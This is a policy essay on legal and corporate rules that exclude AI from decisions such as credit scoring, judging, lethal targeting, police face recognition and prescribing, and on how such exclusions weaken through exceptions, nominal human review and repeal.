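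The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan to applicants with a poor score. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and Article 22 would not cover SCHUFA. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

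This is one of the few legal rules that treat nominal human control as no control. Its weakness is the vague word "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 98 cases out of 100 is surely covered, but it is unclear whether a bank that follows it in 70 is, and an applicant has no way to find out how often the bank does so.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of when fully automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposed text, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A bank, for example, could automate loan decisions without first showing that its staff were unable to make them. This would greatly weaken the idea that decisions are normally made by people.

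### Judges in Europe and China

*The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those whose AI guidelines endorse human review of important decisions, including court rulings. Some governments go further than endorsing review when it comes to judges.

Under Recital 61 of the EU AI Act, AI may support judges but not replace them, and the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". However, the legislators did not include this rule in Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices, and a recital cannot create a prohibition by itself. The Act treats AI that helps a court to interpret facts or apply the law as a high-risk use, which is lawful under conditions.

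China's wording is stronger. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion stating that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, whatever level the technology reaches. That last phrase makes the exclusion fully categorical, and official texts rarely rule out the effect of technical progress so explicitly. The Court's stated concern is that judges should exercise judicial power and bear responsibility for it, so the ground is closer to accountability than to the defendant's dignity.

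The same opinion encourages courts to use AI to find similar cases, draft documents and warn when a ruling departs from the usual pattern. Judges may have to justify ignoring such a warning, but nobody asks them to justify following the pattern. They still decide every case, but the software may gain considerable influence over the results.

France has had a narrower but in one way stricter rule since 1978. A court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing that profiles their personality. The rule applies even if the decision is not based solely on the profile, so having a person sign it does not make it lawful.

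### Killing by algorithm

The claim to a human decision is most persuasive when the decision is to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Such a weapon strikes whatever matches a "target profile", such as a certain shape and heat signature, so the person who activated it does not choose, or even know, exactly what it will hit.

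The ICRC (2021) argues that a decision to kill must come from a moral agent who deliberates, and that software is not one, however sophisticated it becomes. When a machine selects the person to be killed, nobody has recognised that person's dignity or had the chance to hold back from an attack the law allowed. Such restraint resembles mercy in a courtroom. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a related argument in 2013. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. His point about mortality is close to the idea of role reversal, since a machine has no life of its own to risk.

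This goes beyond Sparrow's demand that someone accept responsibility for each death. An officer can meet that demand by taking responsibility for what the weapon does, without having thought about the person it kills.

Ordinary warfare does not meet this standard very well either. An artillery crew that shells a trench never considers the soldiers in it one by one. A defender of the argument from dignity can reply that the crew at least chose that trench at that moment, and that an officer who saw a white flag could stop firing. This difference is real, but it concerns how much somebody knew about the target. That is a matter of degree, and the argument was supposed to give a clear line.

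A harder question is how many additional deaths would be acceptable to keep the decision with a human. Suppose a remotely piloted drone would kill three civilians in an operation and an autonomous one would kill one. The families of the two additional victims would have reason to reject the argument from dignity. The ICRC denies that autonomous weapons will be more precise, because their users know less about the eventual target. That may well be true of current weapons, but it is an argument about performance rather than dignity.

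### The two halves of the Red Cross proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. Other autonomous weapons would be lawful within limits on their targets, duration, area and supervision, so a ship could keep an automatic gun that shoots at missiles.

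The ban on unpredictable weapons is grounded in how they perform. The law already requires users to aim strikes only at military targets, and a user who cannot tell what will trigger a strike cannot do that. An ICRC position paper of December 2025 gives weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. This ground would no longer apply to any weapon whose behaviour engineers learned to predict and explain.

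The ban on targeting people has both a legal and an ethical basis. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and a sensor may not be able to recognise the many ways in which people surrender. Better sensors and software could weaken the legal reason, but the ethical reason would remain even if the weapon never misjudged a surrender.

Dignity only partly explains where the ICRC draws this line. The proposed ban would allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with four soldiers inside, even though an algorithm would kill them as it would soldiers on foot. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to weapons that endanger people indirectly, but considers those concerns most acute when people are the target. The legal reason explains the line better, because a tank remains a military target while a person's status can change in a second. States drew a similar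 line in the 1997 landmine treaty, which bans mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles.

By August 2026 the ICRC was relying less on ethics. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends the ban on targeting people by pointing to likely violations of the laws of war, misuse by police forces, and the spread of the weapons to criminals and terrorists, without mentioning dignity. This was probably sensible, since governments that disagree about dignity may still agree that terrorists should not have these weapons. The risk of misuse also does not shrink as the weapons improve, because a more accurate weapon is more dangerous when misused. But the argument about violations does weaken with better technology, and a ban that depended mainly on it would be open to challenge once an army had convincing test results. The ICRC still made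 the moral argument in public. That same month its president and the UN Secretary-General warned in a joint appeal that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", as The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In the summer of 2026, a group of government experts prepared draft treaty elements that included a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. This is the half of the ICRC's proposal that depends on how the weapons perform. The draft left out the other half, a ban on targeting people, which depends partly on principle.

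Support for some kind of rule was broad. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, so in practice every party has a veto.

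The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. Instead, the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, but it goes only slightly beyond the group's 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted by Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

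At about 2 am on the last night, the text on the screen would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions was gone. The experts may still propose a ban on weapons that target people, but the mandate doesn't require them to. They could comply by writing rules only on testing and supervision, which would amount to permitting machines to choose whom to kill under certain conditions.

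## How exclusions hold, weaken and end

Even if states agree to ban autonomous weapons that target people, the ban might not last. Governments and companies have dropped several rules that excluded AI from a function, some within two years of adopting them.

An exclusion can fail in at least five ways:

- Its ground lapses, because the technology improves or somebody shows that it works.
- Exceptions multiply until the rule covers very little.
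- The people bound by the rule redefine the function, so that what they do no longer seems to count.
- Human control becomes nominal, and the system does the excluded work while a person signs.
- The rule's makers repeal it under pressure.

American rules on police face recognition illustrate most of these. From 2019 through 2021, about two dozen state and local governments restricted the technology, according to Carrier Management (2022). Studies had found it less effective at identifying Black people, and the Black Lives Matter protests strengthened the campaign for restrictions.

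### Virginia: a ban that depended on accuracy

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless the state legislature expressly authorised it. Legislators voted to lift the ban in March 2022, eight months after it took effect (Insurance Journal, *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology*, 2022), and the change became law on 27 April (Plural Policy, *SB 741*, 2022). Members of both parties supported the change, and Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* suggests that they had seen the ban as temporary.

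By then, tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had shown large improvements in accuracy across the industry. The new law replaced the exclusion with a permission whose conditions addressed the old objection. Under the Code of Virginia, police may use only software that has scored at least 98 percent "true positives" in a NIST test, with minimal differences by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors must confirm their results every year.

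The 98 percent threshold does not limit how often the software picks out the wrong person, because it covers only true positives, which are correct matches for people who are in the database. If the police search a million photographs and the software wrongly matches one in 100,000, the search will return about ten innocent people, whether or not it also finds the right one.

Greater accuracy did not satisfy everyone. In *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), the ACLU of Virginia and its allies disputed the vendors' test data, but also opposed any police use of face recognition in principle, even if it made no errors. This second objection had less influence on the new law, which addresses the complaint about errors in some detail.

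It is hard to say how much accuracy mattered to the legislators. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributes the retreat from bans across the country partly to a surge in crime and lobbying by developers. Better test results may have given some legislators a respectable reason to do what they already wanted.

### Vermont: an exception that is hard to refuse

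Vermont was the last state with a near-total ban on police face recognition when its legislators added an exception in 2021 for investigating child sex crimes. One exception does not make a ban ineffective, but this one shows how a ban can start to weaken.

Legislators usually consider each exception by itself, with a sympathetic case in mind, and few of them want to explain why the police should not use every available tool to find an abused child. The next exception is easier to grant because the police have already bought the software and trained officers, and extending its use to murder cases takes only a few words in a bill. If legislators added twenty serious crimes this way, they could end up with a general permission that none of them had voted for.

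This process is not inevitable. EU legislators have so far only added to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

### New Orleans: repeal during a rise in homicides

New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in late 2020. Six of the seven council members voted for it and one was absent, KVIA reported. The ban came after the police admitted that they had hidden their use of the technology from the council for years, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022).

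New Orleans's ban on face recognition lasted less than two years. Homicide reports had risen 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two, and police superintendent Shaun Ferguson asked the council to repeal the ban because "technology is needed to solve these crimes". In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to allow face recognition again. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, who had pushed for the change, signed the ordinance, which requires a judge's approval and limits searches to 39 violent crimes, including murder, rape and stalking, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022).

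The argument for repeal did not depend on the software having improved. It was also a weak explanation of the rise in homicides, since the ban took effect only in 2021, partway through the increase. EPIC and its allies objected that the technology had no demonstrated effect on crime. But during a crime wave the harm from a ban is easy to picture, because the software might have solved any given unsolved murder, whereas the people whom the ban protects from a false match never find out.

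### New Orleans again: alerts from somebody else's cameras

From 2023 the New Orleans police also relied on a much more powerful form of face recognition, which the 2022 ordinance did not allow. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran a network of more than 200 cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by. Its software compared them with a list of wanted people and alerted police officers to any match. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement after two years in *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), and could find no precedent for it in a major American city.

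The council had regulated searches that the police requested in particular cases. Under this arrangement, the police did not request searches or run the software. They received information from a third party, much as they might take a call from a shopkeeper who had recognised a suspect. Yet live face recognition was running on the city's streets, and officers were using it to make arrests. The European Commission's example of a shopping mall that scans faces for itself suggests a similar gap in the AI Act.

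In New Orleans, the redefinition probably failed legally. The advocacy director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance did not permit live face recognition by a third party, and EPIC's *Project Dystopia* calls the practice a clear violation. But the redefinition worked for two years, even though Project NOLA's founder says he was open about it from the start.

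The police paused the alerts in April 2025 after the newspaper began asking questions, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city* (2025). By July the council was considering an ordinance that would authorise live use.

New Orleans adopted its ban because the police had concealed what they were doing, and they concealed it again under a looser rule. Most of the absolute bans that Schwab and colleagues counted are also vulnerable to concealment because they name no way to detect a breach.

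### Reviewers who only sign

Nominal human control can defeat an exclusion even when nobody hides anything. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off refusals of the mismatched claims in batches. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the program was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and that the patients had already received their care.

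At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review. At five minutes each, the doctors would have needed 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 13 full-time doctors. An insurer that wants to save money therefore has a strong reason to let human review become a formality, and a rule that only requires a doctor to make the decision does little to prevent this.

Even a reviewer with enough time may not provide much protection. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise that officials may overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies may even do harm, because they make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm and blame its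 staff for the results.

Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to defer too much to automated advice, support much of this. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
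|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted bad advice best, but still graded fewer than half of the images that came with it correctly. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which probably made the task easier in one respect, because reviewers who see one error in a thousand cases have much less reason to stay alert.

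Training does not seem to solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That half scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others.

However, in three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. People may therefore defer to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. This would not make human control much more reliable, since a reviewer who defers for either reason will miss the same errors.

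Green would require an agency to show that human oversight works before relying on it, and then to obtain public approval. The agency could test oversight by planting known errors among real cases. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. If a benefits office planted 100 wrong refusals and its officials caught 30, it would know that its human oversight was mostly nominal. It could then try having officials decide each case before they saw the program's recommendation.

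### Google drops a pledge

Companies can exclude their own AI from a function, and they can reverse that decision faster than legislatures can. In 2018, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

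Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the change, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. In the new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which amounts to a conditional permission.

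Google's reason for removing AI weapons from its list of exclusions in 2025 was about its rivals and its country's rivals. It does not imply that AI weapons have become more accurate or less objectionable since 2018. Google had warned that the original list might change but had not explained what would justify removing an item, so employees who disagreed in 2025 had no agreed standard to appeal to.

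### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A limit in a contract is firmer than a published principle, because the customer has agreed to it. Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out what happened next, based on a court opinion:

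1. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by 27 February.
3. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
4. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk".
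5. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Amodei's public statement of 26 February gave a different kind of ground for each limit. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on performance grounds, writing that current models were not reliable enough, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in either use, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Going by these statements, the two sides disagreed more about who should set the limits than about what the military should do with AI.

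The courts have so far reached opposite results on two parallel designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

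On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

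Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. Even a complete victory in court would not make those limits apply to the Pentagon's other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within days of Anthropic's refusal. Keeping AI out of a function entirely requires a rule that binds the buyer or every supplier, because a single supplier can withhold only its own system. The dispute also suggests why a company might hesitate to set such a limit, since the department used its security powers as well as its freedom to buy elsewhere.

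### Utah opens prescribing in stages

A government that expects pressure on an exclusion could plan how to relax it. Utah is trying this with prescriptions, which its law normally reserves for licensed professionals. State officials have waived that requirement for selected companies, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

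In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which AI from a company called Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
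3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The system can choose only from preapproved skin treatments and does not handle severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a process that is stricter in some respects. In the first stage, two physicians approve each prescription, and a company may apply to move on only after they have agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases. The AI must also have caught every "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient it should refuse to treat. A system that misses a benchmark cannot advance, and one that fails seriously returns to full review. In the final stage, monthly audits cover at least 10 percent of prescriptions.

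Under the formula for testing safety functions, if the AI makes no harmful error with 100 patients, the state can be 95 percent confident that it makes such errors in fewer than about 3 percent of cases. After 500 patients without a harmful error, the limit falls to 0.6 percent. That limit seems adequate for acne creams, whose most common side effect is irritated skin, but it would be alarming for a drug that could kill. The Utah office requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has excluded controlled substances, such as opioids, from every prescribing pilot so far.

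Later checks may also miss rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is dangerous. A random 10 percent sample has a 10 percent chance of including it. Auditors who sampled this way every month for a year would have about a 72 percent chance of seeing at least one of the twelve dangerous prescriptions, but by then most of the patients would have taken the drug.

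Automation bias is a problem for the 95 percent benchmark. If physicians see the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds, a high rate of agreement may partly measure their deference to it. The state could get a better test by having physicians prescribe first and compare their decisions with the AI's afterwards.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows how the politics can go wrong. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started, and on 20 April called for its immediate suspension. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgment, because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. Officials refused the next day because physicians were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*,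 2026).

The board now has a working group that reviews proposals, and the state has tightened Doctronic's terms. The company originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total before moving to the next phase, but must now complete 250 in each group of medicines. This is an improvement, because a good record with blood pressure pills is little evidence of how well the company will handle antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

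A remaining weakness is that the Utah office, which helps decide whether a company has passed, must foster innovation as well as protect the public. The head of the relevant licensing agency must also sign each agreement, which provides some check. There is also legal doubt. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own requirements, so federal law might still require a human prescriber or approval of the software.

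Lifting an exclusion in stages suits cases where the exclusion rests on AI's performance, because each stage produces evidence about whether that reason still holds. Such evidence cannot settle an objection based on principle. If patients had a claim to a human doctor's judgment, 500 successful AI prescriptions would not satisfy that claim, although Utah does let patients speak to a physician at any time free of charge.

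### Designs that help a line last

Utah's waivers last at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months each. When a waiver ends, the old rule applies again. This protects the exclusion better than an expiry date on the ban would, because doing nothing restores it. Other designs guard against different failures:

| Design | What it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | Repeal for an unrelated reason | Shows opponents which argument to attack |
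| Stated condition for lifting | Gradual concession | The threshold may be too easy to meet |
| Review date | A ban that outlives its reason | Gives opponents regular chances to end it |
| Supermajority | Repeal in a crisis | Also protects outdated bans |
| Treaty | Repeal by one state alone | Slow to negotiate, and states can leave |
| Verification | Secret breaches and nominal control | Needs access that the other side may refuse |

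A stated ground would have helped in Virginia if the legislature had recorded an objection to surveillance as well as to errors. A condition for lifting the ban should then test whether those objections still apply. Virginia's accuracy threshold only partly tests for errors and does not test for surveillance. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sets a less precise condition by tying its restriction on the least understood AI to the state of knowledge "at the time of publication". The pledges on human control of nuclear launches include no condition for lifting them, which is appropriate if the states intend them to be permanent.

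Frequent reviews increase the risk of ending an exclusion that ought to stay. Suppose each review has a 10 percent chance of making that mistake. Over ten years, annual reviews would have a 65 percent chance of ending the exclusion, compared with 19 percent for reviews every five years. Frequent reviews make more sense when the technology is changing quickly and a mistaken ban would do a lot of harm.

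The effect of a supermajority requirement depends on its wording. In New Orleans, four of the seven council members voted to lift the ban, two voted against and one was absent. A requirement of two-thirds of all members would have saved the ban, because lifting it would have taken five votes. If the requirement had been two-thirds of those voting, four votes would have been enough. A council could also abolish its own requirement by an ordinary majority, unless a higher law such as the city charter protected it.

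Treaties make repeal slower and more public, but they do not prevent it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all decided in 2025 to leave the 1997 landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice expires cannot leave until the war ends. The five states therefore had to act before any war began, and their allies and Russia could see them do it.

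Verification may matter more than any of the other designs, because people who can break a rule unnoticed have no need to repeal it. In 2022 Virginia required its police to publish data on their face recognition searches every year, and told a state agency to analyse the data and make recommendations by November 2025. The agency, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, did so in *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025). Virginia allows its police to use face recognition, but the public there probably knows more about that use than the people of New Orleans did about their police's use under a ban. Published data still depend on the police reporting honestly, so independent auditors should also be able to inspect the software's logs.

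### Rigid lines and revisable ones

The best argument for a rigid line is that people can recognise when somebody crosses it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed why the armies of the Second World War largely refrained from using poison gas. "No gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Each side might answer those questions in its own favour and then suspect the other of cheating. "No AI in the launch decision" has the same advantage over a rule that allows AI with a sufficiently low error rate, because rivals could neither measure that rate nor agree on how low it should be.

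A rigid prohibition also protects the people who have to defend it. An official who can say that the law forbids something does not have to win an argument about every sympathetic case. Once the law allows exceptions for good reasons, people who want an exception will keep offering good reasons, any of which could be enough to get it.

The argument for making exclusions revisable is that people ignore rules once following them means giving up too much. If AI could diagnose a disease far better than doctors, a permanent ban would probably drive patients and doctors to use it secretly, without tests or records. They might also take other bans less seriously. If the ban could change in response to evidence, they would have a lawful way to get access, and the state could learn what happens when the AI is used.

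The history of New Orleans fits poorly with both the argument that rigid bans resist pressure and the argument that looser rules bring compliance. The rigid ban gave way within two years, and the police soon went beyond the looser rule. Without a way to detect breaches, neither kind of rule was likely to hold.

Where breaches are detectable, the choice between a permanent ban and a revisable one should depend mostly on whether a trial can be safe. Utah can learn from 100 acne patients and reverse course if the results are bad, so a permanent ban there would sacrifice useful evidence for little protection. No state can safely run a similar trial of automated nuclear launches, and an exception made in a crisis could leave no chance to correct a mistake. A permanent ban makes more sense in that case, even though the reason for it might one day no longer apply.

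Legislators can make an exclusion permanent and every exception to it temporary. Each exception then expires unless its supporters successfully defend it again, so supporters of the exclusion don't have to do anything to keep it whole.
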